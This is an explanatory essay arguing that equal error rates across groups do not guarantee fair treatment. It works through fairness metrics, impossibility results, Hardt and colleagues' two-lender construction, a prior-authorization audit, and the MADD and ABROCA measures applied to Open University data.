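# Why equal predictive performance across groups does not guarantee fair treatment

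## What equal performance means and how it is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether the rules and models used to decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or extra tuition treat any group unfairly. Much of the field's work compares performance across groups. For example, a model counts as fair to men and women if it is wrong about both equally often. Such a model can still treat the two groups very differently, because the number of mistakes in a group does not determine how much harm they do, whom they affect or how the model came to make them. *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, a 2023 paper by Verger, Lallé and colleagues on predicting student success, introduced the distinction between performance-oriented fairness, which compares how accurate a model is in each group, and behaviour-oriented fairness, which looks at how the model distributes its outputs among people, apart from its accuracy.

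### One tool, two groups

Suppose a college uses a tool called a classifier to flag students at risk of failing a course. The classifier uses what the college knows about each student to compute a score, which in this example lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for students who look more likely to fail. It flags every student whose score reaches a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. The target is the recorded outcome that the tool's makers trained it to predict and against which they count its errors. In this example, the target is whether the student failed.

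Two groups, A and B, take the course, with 1,000 students in each, and 300 in each fail. That share, 30%, is the base rate. In each group the tool flags 210 of the 300 who go on to fail and, wrongly, 70 of the 700 who go on to pass. A confusion matrix, which crosses predictions with true outcomes, is therefore the same for both groups:

| Each group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
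| Fails | 210 (true positives) | 90 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Passes | 70 (false positives) | 630 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means "fails", as is usual for tools that assess risk. In hiring or admissions, people tend to code the welcome outcome as positive, so a false positive is someone who was hired or admitted by mistake. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this switch a frequent source of confusion.

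The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of passing students whom the tool wrongly flags (70 of 700, or 10%). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of failing students whom it misses (90 of 300, or 30%). Accuracy is the share of all students whom it classifies correctly (840 of 1,000, or 84%). Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged students who do fail (210 of 280, or 75%). The two error rates are shares of the students who had a given outcome, while precision is a share of the students who got a given prediction, and different people have reason to care about each. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) uses hiring as an example. A qualified applicant may care most about the chance that a qualified person gets the job, while the firm may care most about how many of its hires are qualified.

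### The parity tests

Any of these rates can be used to test fairness by comparing its value in the two groups. Accuracy parity holds if the share of correct predictions is the same in both. Berk and colleagues note in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) that this test is not commonly used because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Accuracy also makes a tool look better than it is when one outcome is common. If the college's tool flagged nobody, it would still be right about 70% of the students in each group.

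The best-known test of error rates comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They named it equalized odds; it also goes by error-rate parity. A classifier satisfies it if, among people with the same true outcome, group membership makes no difference to the prediction:

P(flagged | outcome, group A) = P(flagged | outcome, group B)

For a yes-or-no prediction of which students will fail, equalized odds requires groups to have equal false negative rates among students who fail and equal false positive rates among students who pass. A looser version, equal opportunity, covers only people with the desirable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay.

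Demographic parity does not take the true outcome into account. It holds if the classifier flags the same share of each group. A stricter version requires the scores to have the same distribution in each group. American employment law has a roughly similar test, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. In practice, researchers report how far a model is from parity rather than whether it passes or fails. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for instance, gives the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference for every domain it covers.

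A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. A stricter definition also requires the score to match that rate, so that 70% of the students with a score of 0.7 fail in both A and B. The corresponding test for flags is predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a calibrated score can still give unequal precision at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be spread differently in the two groups.

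The college's tool passes all of these tests when they are applied to its flags. Its accuracy and both error rates are the same across groups. In each group, the tool flags 28% of students, and 75% of the flagged students fail, compared with 12.5% of the others.

### Comparing whole curves

All these counts come from one threshold. If the college lowers it, the tool will catch more of the failing students and wrongly flag more of the passing ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate, the share of failing students the tool catches, against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The example gives only one point on each group's curve, at a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 70%.

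The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing student has a higher score than a randomly chosen passing one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction. Comparing the AUC of two groups is a quick check on performance, but two curves that cross can enclose the same area. The Absolute Between-ROC Area (ABROCA), a measure from education research, avoids this by adding up the gaps between the curves regardless of sign:

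ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

Here t is the false positive rate, which ranges from 0 to 1. According to *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022), the result lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean a smaller difference between the groups.

These measures can disagree. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen et al., 2026) audited four neural networks that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly, using 15.9 million mathematics answers from 118,971 students. It compared students whose records showed eligibility for free school meals or similar support, a British proxy for poverty, with students who were not eligible. At a threshold of 0.5, the equalized odds difference (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) was about 0.09 for all four networks, too close to rank them. ABROCA did separate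 them. It was 0.023 for the most accurate network and 0.018 for the other three, and the difference persisted when the students were resampled. The demographic parity difference was the largest of the three measures, at 0.11 or more, but part of it came from the gap in how often the two groups actually answered correctly, 52.9% against 60.0%.

ABROCA cannot fall below zero, so chance alone raises it in small samples. Dang and colleagues therefore compared each value with the values they got after randomly shuffling the group labels.

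### Why the tests conflict

The college's tool can pass everything at once because the two groups fail equally often. Chouldechova derived an identity that shows what happens otherwise. With p for the base rate,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the counts in the confusion matrix. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the failing students. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one for every three correct flags at 75% precision. Multiplying by p/(1 − p) converts wrong flags per failing student into wrong flags per passing student. In the example, 0.3/0.7 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.7 = 0.10, the same 10% as before.

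Now let only 200 of the 1,000 students in group B fail, and leave A as it was. For B the factor p/(1 − p) drops from 0.43 to 0.25, so at least one other term has to move. Suppose that the tool still misses 30% of B's failing students. The college can then match A on false positives, on precision or on the share of students flagged, but only on one of them:

| | Group A | B, same error rates | B, same precision | B, same share flagged |
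|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 5.8% | 17.5% |
| Precision | 75% | 64% | 75% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 28% | 22% | 19% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 86% | 89% | 80% |

The conflict is general and follows from averaging. The share of a group that the tool flags is its true positive rate times p plus its false positive rate times 1 − p. If both rates are equal across groups but the base rate p is not, the shares flagged differ by the gap in base rates times the gap between the true and false positive rates. That product is zero only if the tool flags failing and passing students at the same rate. Calibration creates a similar conflict. A calibrated score must average to the base rate in each group. If students who fail have the same average score, m₁, in A and B, and students who pass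 have the same average score, m₀, in both, then p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ must hold for two different values of p. This is possible only if m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which means that the tool predicts perfectly.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that last result. It also proves that even coming close to satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Outside the exceptions that the theorem names, no classifier satisfies all the conditions, and Patty and Penn warn against the common misreading that such criteria are merely hard to combine.

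Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use a hypothetical bank to show that a classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity and still be no better than random selection. In their example, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay their mortgages on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In both groups, the classifier selects 30% of the people who repay and 30% of those who do not.

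The best-known real case is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, those base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap.

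The dispute over fairness criteria predates COMPAS. As *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that these could not all hold at once. The paper also proves that if the data of two groups differ at all, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still violates some criterion not on it, even with equal base rates. The proof counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness, which is a broad standard, since many differences harm nobody. Still, it means that passing every check on a list, as the college tool did, does not prove that a model is fair.

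### The case for equal error rates

If the tests conflict, someone has to choose among them. Hardt and colleagues argued for equalized odds, mainly against demographic parity, which requires accepting the same share of each group and can therefore forbid a perfect predictor. If borrowers in one group default more often than those in another, a lender who knew exactly who would repay could not lend to just those people, because the shares accepted would differ. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction, since a classifier without errors has error rates of zero in every group. It also forbids accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other at the same overall rate, which demographic parity allows.

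Equalized odds is also easy to check from outside. An auditor needs each person's group, prediction and true outcome, but not the features or the workings of the model, so the check works even for credit scores and other products whose makers keep the formula secret. Hardt and colleagues call tests of this kind oblivious. They used one to avoid subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features, but acknowledged that every oblivious test has inherent limits. The auditor also needs the outcomes to be reliable, whereas demographic parity can be checked without outcomes, which Bargh and colleagues give as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on it.

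The remaining argument is about who bears the burden of poor prediction. Suppose a lender predicts default well for white applicants and badly for others. If it uses a single profit-maximizing cut-off, it rejects creditworthy people more often in the badly predicted group. Equalized odds shifts the burden to the lender by preventing it from exploiting its better predictions for white applicants. Its performance in every group falls to the level it can achieve in the group it predicts worst. The lender loses profit as a result, but can recover it by gathering better data.

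Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate a lender's profit under different rules, assuming the lender makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. One cut-off for all races would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Losing a fifth of the profit under equalized odds would give the lender a strong incentive to improve its predictions, provided that better data exist and somebody enforces the rule.

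Critics object that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality makes predictions worse than necessary for some people. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates show which group bears the burden of misclassification, and that if no amount of work can improve the rates for one group, it is fair to ask whether machine learning should be used for that decision at all. This argument supports treating error rates as a warning sign more than as a target to optimize. Hardt and colleagues took a similar view of their own test. They offered it as a way to find problems that need closer investigation, and said that satisfying it, or any other oblivious measure, is not conclusive "proof of fairness".

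## What equal error rates leave undetermined

The warning that equal error rates are no proof of fairness follows from a short argument:

1. Whether an institution treats people fairly depends on facts such as what its errors cost them, which standard it applies to them, whom the errors hit and on what grounds it decides.
2. Two systems can have the same error rates in every group and still differ in these facts.
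3. Equal error rates therefore cannot guarantee fair treatment.

The college's tool wrongly flags 70 passing students and misses 90 failing ones in each group. Those counts stay the same if a flag gives students in group A free tutoring but removes students in group B from the course. They also stay the same if the college flags students in group A at scores of 0.5 or above but those in group B only at 0.7 or above, if all 70 wrongly flagged students in group B have part-time jobs, or if the tool relies on attendance for one group and home address for the other. Anyone who thinks at least one of these changes could make the college's conduct unfair accepts the first premise.

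The argument above does not show that error rates are irrelevant to fairness. Some critics do hold that view, and *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) quotes one who writes that "false positive rate equality does not track anything about fairness". But doctors take temperatures even though a normal one does not guarantee that a patient is healthy. If a lender turns away half of the creditworthy applicants in one group and almost none in another, somebody should find out why.

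Equal error rates could still be necessary for fairness, even if they do not guarantee it. Some philosophers believe they are necessary, and they can accept every step of the argument above. The case against this requirement needs separate evidence. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that models that perform as well as possible in each subgroup generally do not perform equally well across subgroups, because the subgroups' data differ. Performance can therefore be unequal even when the developer has done its best for everyone. Hardt and colleagues also said that a violation of equalized odds does not prove unfairness.

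### Two lenders with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved that no oblivious test, even one that uses a finer statistic than error rates, can be relied on to expose the differences in the college example. Such a test depends only on the joint distribution of the target, the group and the prediction or score, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. For yes-or-no flags in two groups there are eight combinations, and the two groups' confusion matrices contain all eight counts.

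The proof uses two lending scenarios. In both, the target Y is 1 if a borrower repays and −1 if not. Group membership A is also 1 or −1, and half of the applicants belong to each group.

In Scenario I, the lender knows two features of each applicant. X₁ is a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and in the construction it simply equals A. X₂ summarizes the applicant's financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. The distributions are:

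- P(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay)), so 88% of group 1 repay and 12% of group −1.
- X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Financial activity therefore averages 1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters, whatever their group.

Financial activity predicts repayment imperfectly, so a lender that wants the best predictions will also use the repayment record of the applicant's group. The best score is R* = X₂ + A. If two applicants from different groups have the same financial activity, the one from group 1 scores two points higher. Hardt and colleagues say this seems like profiling.

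In Scenario II, the lender knows X₃, the applicant's income, measured on a scale that can go below zero. Group membership affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment:

- In group a, X₃ is normal with variance 1. Its mean is a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) and a − 1 otherwise.
- P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2xy)).

Here the best score is income, R* = X₃. Once the lender knows an applicant's income, knowing the applicant's group does not improve the prediction, and using income alone does not seem like direct discrimination.

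R* violates equalized odds in both scenarios. The best score that satisfies it, written R̃, is R* minus A in each case, but that subtraction means something different to each lender:

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, R* | Financial activity plus group | Income |
| Best score with equal error rates, R̃ | Financial activity | Income minus group |

If each lender approves everyone who scores above 0, the distributions give the following rates, which are the same in both scenarios:

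| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved under R* | 98% | 50% |
| Defaulters approved under R* | 50% | 2% |
| Repayers approved under R̃ | 84% | 84% |
| Defaulters approved under R̃ | 16% | 16% |

The last two rows prove the second premise. Under R̃, each lender has equal error rates across groups, and the two lenders' rates are identical. In Scenario I, the lender ignores group membership and applies one standard to everyone's financial activity. In Scenario II, the lender requires an income above 1 from applicants in group 1 but only above −1 from applicants in group −1. The lenders use different standards and decide on different grounds, but they can't be told apart by their error rates.

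### Why the numbers match

Hardt and colleagues compare the whole joint distribution to show that the scenarios agree on every oblivious test, not just at one cut-off. This distribution consists of the size of each group, how R* is distributed within each group, and the chance of repayment for each combination of score and group.

The group sizes are equal by design, and each group's scores have the same distribution in both scenarios. In Scenario I, the scores in group 1 are a mixture of two bell curves. The 88% who repay have financial activity centred on 1, and adding A = 1 centres their scores on 2. The other 12% have financial activity centred on −1, so their scores are centred on 0. The definition of income in Scenario II gives group 1 exactly the same mixture. In group −1, both scenarios have 12% of the scores centred on 0 and 88% on −2.

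That leaves the chance of repayment. In Scenario II it is 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) for anyone with a score of r, by definition. In Scenario I it follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of repayment before seeing the evidence by the strength of the evidence. Before looking at financial activity, the odds that a member of group a repays are e^(2a) to 1. An applicant with score r has financial activity of r − a, and a value of that size is e^(2(r − a)) times as likely among repayers as among defaulters. The product is

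e^(2a) × e^(2(r − a)) = e^(2r)

The odds, e^(2r) to 1, no longer depend on the group. They correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), as in Scenario II. Since R̃ is R* minus A in both scenarios, its distribution must also match. Any test that uses only the target, the group and these scores will therefore give the same result for both lenders.

### Seeing the features does not help

Suppose the auditor obtains the full records, with all three features for every applicant. Because the features satisfy X₃ = X₁ + X₂, the same data fit both scenarios equally well. Repayment may shape financial activity, as in Scenario I, or income may determine repayment, as in Scenario II. To choose between them, the auditor has to know what each feature represents and what causes what.

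Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues extended the point to all observational criteria in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). These criteria may use the features as well as the group, target and prediction, but they still cannot settle conclusively whether a system is fair. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives an example from university admissions. Gender may influence the decision directly, or it may affect people's chances only by influencing which department they apply to. Both cases can produce the same data, though many people would judge them differently.

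Passing a statistical test for unfairness is no more decisive than failing one. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that admissions data can pass a test for statistical dependence on sex even though sex directly affects the decision. The paper therefore calls fairness in the causal sense "undecidable" when the data pass. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a theorem that observed data alone are almost never enough to determine what would have happened to people had they belonged to another group. Causal tests can establish more, but only with added assumptions about how the data arose.

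### What the proof does not show

The proof applies to every oblivious test, so replacing equalized odds with another such test would not help an auditor tell the two lenders apart. R* is calibrated in both scenarios, since a given score means the same chance of repayment in either group, so an auditor who relied on calibration would clear both lenders, including the one that profiles. Under equalized odds, the auditor would object to both, including the one that looks only at income. Demographic parity doesn't separate them either. In both scenarios, a cut-off of 0 approves 92% of group 1 and 8% of group −1 under R*, and 76% and 24% under R̃.

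ABROCA, the area between the groups' ROC curves, is zero for both R* and R̃. In each group, repayers' scores are centred two points above defaulters' scores, so the groups' curves coincide, even though a given point on the curve corresponds to a different threshold in each group. A measure that compares whole curves can therefore be zero despite a gap as large as 98% versus 50% at the threshold the lender uses.

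The construction is also a single, simplified example, with bell curves and base rates of 88% and 12%. It proves that indistinguishable pairs exist, but it does not show how often real lenders form such pairs or whether any particular system that passes an error-rate test is unfair.

Equal error rates also do not settle which of the two lenders acts fairly. Profiling looks worse than lending on income, but if past discrimination depressed one group's income, a lender that relies on income carries that disadvantage into its decisions. People can also disagree about whether R̃ is fair in Scenario II, where applicants from the two groups face different income requirements. Hardt and colleagues compare this to affirmative action and defend it because they think the lender should bear the cost of its own uncertainty. Anyone who defines fair treatment only as equal error rates would have to regard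 the two uses of R̃ as equally fair. Hardt and colleagues do not go that far, since they offered their test only as a prompt for closer investigation.

### Does a predictor owe people only accuracy?

A natural objection to the first premise, for people who build models, is that a predictor only estimates how likely something is. If it does this equally well for everyone, nothing more is required of it, and any questions about costs and standards are for whoever acts on the estimate. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a conference handout, attributes this view to "minimalists", who would focus on model performance and leave social costs to policymakers.

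Bothmann and colleagues argue that a model cannot be unfair in itself, because it takes no action against anyone, and that good predictions are necessary for fairness. But they require each person's estimate to equal that person's own probability of the outcome, which is a far stricter standard than equal error rates across groups. Group error rates are averages, so they can match even when many individual estimates are badly off. Even a perfect model of the recorded features would give the same estimate to two people who share those features but differ in some unrecorded way.

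Bothmann and colleagues consider treatment fair if it follows an agreed rule that links what someone receives to some relevant quality, such as income in the case of taxes. Before anyone can apply the rule, society has to choose the relevant quality, the attributes to protect and the shape of the rule. A model's accuracy doesn't settle any of these choices. Where the law protects an attribute such as ethnicity, they want the model to predict outcomes in a fictitious world where that attribute has no effect on the target. Comparing its predictions with real outcomes would then measure the wrong errors.

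A lending example from Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, shows how much happens after the prediction. A bank earns α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. It profits from lending when the probability of repayment, p, is high enough:

p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

Suppose a default costs the bank 60 and the bank earns nothing on money it doesn't lend. If a repaid loan earns 20, the bank lends to people with more than a 75% chance of repaying. If it raises its interest rate and earns 40, the threshold falls to 60%, assuming the higher rate doesn't itself cause more defaults. The predictions are the same, but people with a 60% to 75% chance of repaying now also get loans. A decision rule that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another.

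Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole decision system. In their view, judges create racial discrimination by basing decisions on the COMPAS score, which does not create it by itself. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a law review article, similarly argues that a score that means the same thing in every group helps people form beliefs about a person, whereas questions of fairness usually concern what people do.

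Patty and Penn (2023) also show, in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, that statistical notions of fairness are theoretically disconnected from notions based on people's welfare. They do find conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness (roughly, nobody would prefer to be in someone else's position). An auditor who wants to use equal error rates as evidence about welfare therefore has to check that those conditions hold.

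The objection, then, divides responsibility between the people who make predictions and those who act on them, but it doesn't reduce what they jointly owe the borrower or the student. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* rejects even that division, because it holds that predictions must themselves meet a standard of justice. Under this standard, a model is just only if its developers could not improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. A model with equal error rates can still fall short, for instance if cheap additional data would cut its errors in the disadvantaged group. The reason for poor performance matters too. The handout gives the example of exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. It regards this as a more serious wrong than a gap with an innocent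 statistical cause, even though the error counts can be the same.

### An audit that rests on error rates

A recent audit in American health insurance illustrates these limits. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they check whether a treatment meets their medical criteria before agreeing to cover it. Anterior, a company that automates this work, built a system that reads a patient's records, applies the insurer's guideline and recommends either approval or escalation to a human reviewer, but never denial. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines.

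They tested whether the system disagreed with the nurses equally often in each group. They rejected equal approval rates as a goal because medical need and the proper guidelines can differ by age or sex. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points in advance and concluded there was no meaningful disparity if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lay within it. They also calculated statistical power, here the chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, and treated 0.80 as sufficient.

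| Groups compared | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Aged 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Non-white and white | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | 0.51 |
| Low and high socioeconomic status | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | 0.88 |

The small gaps are good evidence that the system agrees with the nurses about equally often across groups defined by sex, age and socioeconomic status (which Selvaraj and colleagues inferred from the type of insurance). The gaps stayed small when they adjusted for the guideline in use. If the system had worked much worse for women than for men, the audit would very probably have shown it.

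The evidence on race is much weaker. Race was missing in 86.9% of cases, which left only 164 patients identified as non-white. With a power of 0.51, the test would miss a true gap of 5 points about half the time. After adjustment for the guideline and one other characteristic, the interval crossed the tolerance limit in every version of the analysis, and Selvaraj and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

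The tolerance is also wide for a system that errs in about 6% of cases. Under the audit's rule, error rates of 6% for women and 9.5% for men would have counted as no meaningful disparity, even though men would have faced errors over 50% more often.

The audit compares only overall error rates, both raw and adjusted for guidelines and patient characteristics. These rates combine 230 false approvals, where the nurse would have escalated the case, with 203 unnecessary escalations, which can delay a patient's care. The audit therefore tests accuracy parity, which could hold even if one group received most of the false approvals and another most of the unnecessary escalations.

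Selvaraj and colleagues also could not test calibration because the system gives no probability scores. They did not examine combinations such as older non-white women, and they acknowledge that their broad categories may hide effects on these subgroups. They did not test whether the system relies on race or sex when the records mention them. Because they measure errors against the nurses' decisions, a system that copied a biased reviewer perfectly would have an error rate of zero.

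All of this comes from the system's developer, Anterior, which also chose the tolerance and trained the nurses who supplied the reference decisions. Selvaraj and colleagues themselves call for routine, independent audits. An outside auditor with the same files could begin by reporting false approvals and unnecessary escalations separately for each group.

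## Differences in the scores behind the decisions

Unlike Anterior's system, most classifiers give scores, and two people who get the same decision may have very different ones. A confusion matrix doesn't show this, because it records only which side of the threshold each person fell on. Verger and colleagues proposed the Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD), which measures such differences by comparing the whole spread of scores in two groups, without using the true outcomes.

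### How MADD works

To compute MADD, an analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, works out what share of each group has a score in each bin, and adds up the differences regardless of sign:

MADD = Σₖ |d_A,k − d_B,k|

Here d_A,k is the share of group A with scores in bin k. MADD is 0 if the two histograms are identical and 2 if they don't overlap at all. Verger and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.01, which gives 101 bins, but five are enough for an illustration:

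| Score | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The differences add up to 30 percentage points, so MADD is 0.30. Half of that, 15%, is the share of either group whose scores would have to change for the histograms to match. The groups' flag rates can also differ by at most 15 points at any threshold on a bin boundary. A threshold of 0.4 would flag 50% of A and 35% of B, a gap of 15 points, while a threshold of 0.6 would flag 25% of A and 15% of B, a gap of 10 points.

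Since MADD reduces two histograms to one number, Verger and colleagues also plot the histograms as smoothed curves and look for two patterns. "Unequal treatment" means the model gives one group higher scores on average. "Stereotypical judgement" means the model gives many members of a group the same score, which produces tall, narrow peaks in the curve.

Two groups can have the same average score even when their scores are distributed differently. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example. One group has four members who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, while all six members of the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but no score appears in both, so MADD is 2.

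The plots can't establish everything that the names of the patterns imply. If base rates differ, any model that predicts reasonably well will give the groups different average scores, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Peaks can come from the type of model. For example, a classifier that scores each student by the share of the five most similar past students who passed can give only six different scores.

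### The Open University experiment

Verger and colleagues tested MADD on public data from 2013 and 2014 from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. They predicted whether students would pass a course from eight features: gender, age, disability, previous education, neighbourhood deprivation, earlier attempts at the course, credits studied and clicks on the course material. A high score means that a student is likely to pass, the reverse of what it means in the college's tool. They left out students who withdrew, about a quarter of the records, so the models only had to separate students who passed from those who stayed and failed.

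The experiment covered a social science course, BBB, and a science and technology course, FFF. For each course, Verger and colleagues trained four common classifiers:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.
- Nearest neighbours uses the outcomes of the most similar students.
- A decision tree sorts students by a series of questions about their features.
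- Naive Bayes combines the features as if they were unrelated among students with the same outcome.

Gender, poverty and disability defined the groups to compare, but they were also inputs to the models. The results for BBB were as follows, with MADD before the slash and ABROCA after it:

| Course BBB | Gender | Poverty | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.72 / 0.02 | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.57 / 0.03 |
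| Nearest neighbours | 1.13 / 0.08 | 1.12 / 0.06 | 0.93 / 0.06 |
| Decision tree | 0.69 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.05 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.52 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.02 | 1.37 / 0.04 |

For poverty, logistic regression and the decision tree had the same ABROCA, 0.03, but their MADDs were 1.85 and 0.85. A MADD of 1.85 means the histograms for poorer and better-off students overlapped by only 7.5%. In FFF, the four ABROCA values for poverty ranged from 0.03 to 0.05, while the MADD values ranged from 0.47 to 1.06. Verger and colleagues concluded that fair predictive performance does not guarantee fair behaviour.

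According to the paper's plots, every model except naive Bayes gave BBB students from less deprived areas lower scores on average. MADD has no direction, so it would be the same if students from more deprived areas had the lower scores.

They also found that imbalance in the data did not reliably predict MADD. Fewer than 9% of BBB students had declared a disability, yet three of the four models had their lowest MADD for that feature. A model may predict badly for a group with few members, but MADD does not measure how well it predicts. Naive Bayes had the lowest MADD for gender in both courses, but its accuracy was only 62%, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 70% of the time. Verger and colleagues say that such a model is unusable in practice, and recommend computing MADD only for models that already predict well enough.

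### Why a low ABROCA does not mean equal error rates

A low ABROCA shows that the groups' ROC curves are similar, but it doesn't guarantee that a model makes similar numbers of errors in each group, although Verger and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. ABROCA was zero for the lenders' best score, R*, even though the groups' error rates at a shared threshold were far apart, because the two groups reached the same point on the curve at different thresholds.

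Hardt and colleagues call such ROC curves "matching". Equalized odds requires "identical" curves, where each threshold also puts both groups at the same point on the curve.

When logistic regression uses poverty as a yes-or-no input, it adds the same amount to the sum that determines each poorer student's score. This doesn't change how students rank within their own group, so each group's ROC curve, and therefore ABROCA, stays the same. But it shifts one group's scores relative to the other's, and if the scores within each group are close together, a shift of a few hundredths can push MADD almost to 2. This may be why logistic regression had the highest MADD for every feature in BBB but some of the lowest ABROCA values.

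The ABROCA values in the experiment are also hard to distinguish from chance. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with the same true ROC curve 1,000 times at each sample size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. It was higher when one group or one outcome was rare. The BBB test set had 1,590 students, so an ABROCA of 0.03 is close to what equal curves would produce, and the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 is weak evidence of which model is fairer.

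Verger and colleagues did not report error rates for each group, but MADD itself shows that some of these rates must have differed. Hardt and colleagues extend equalized odds from decisions to scores: among people with the same outcome, scores must have the same distribution in every group. Error rates are then equal at any threshold. Suppose a score meets this condition. Let f_k be the share of failing students with a score in bin k and s_k the share of passing students, both the same in A and B. With base rates p_A and p_B,

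d_A,k = p_A·f_k + (1 − p_A)·s_k

d_B,k = p_B·f_k + (1 − p_B)·s_k

d_A,k − d_B,k = (p_A − p_B)(f_k − s_k)

The shares f_k add up to 1, and so do the shares s_k, so the absolute differences between them add up to at most 2. Therefore

MADD ≤ 2 × |p_A − p_B|

If a score satisfies equalized odds, its MADD is at most twice the gap in base rates. The logistic regression, with a MADD of 1.85, could therefore satisfy equalized odds only if the groups' pass rates were at least 92.5 points apart. In BBB, about 70% of students had the more common outcome, and the two poverty groups made up 42.3% and 57.7% of the course. Even if everyone in the larger group had the common outcome, about 29% of the smaller group would have it too, leaving a gap of 71 points and a maximum MADD of 1.42. The logistic regression scores must therefore have violated equalized odds for poverty. The decision tree, with a MADD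 of 0.85, could satisfy equalized odds only if the gap were at least 42.5 points, which is possible but would be very large.

The experiment shows that ABROCA can miss a large difference between groups. An analyst could have found this difference by comparing error rates at several thresholds, so the experiment is not an example of scores that pass a full error-rate test but fail on MADD.

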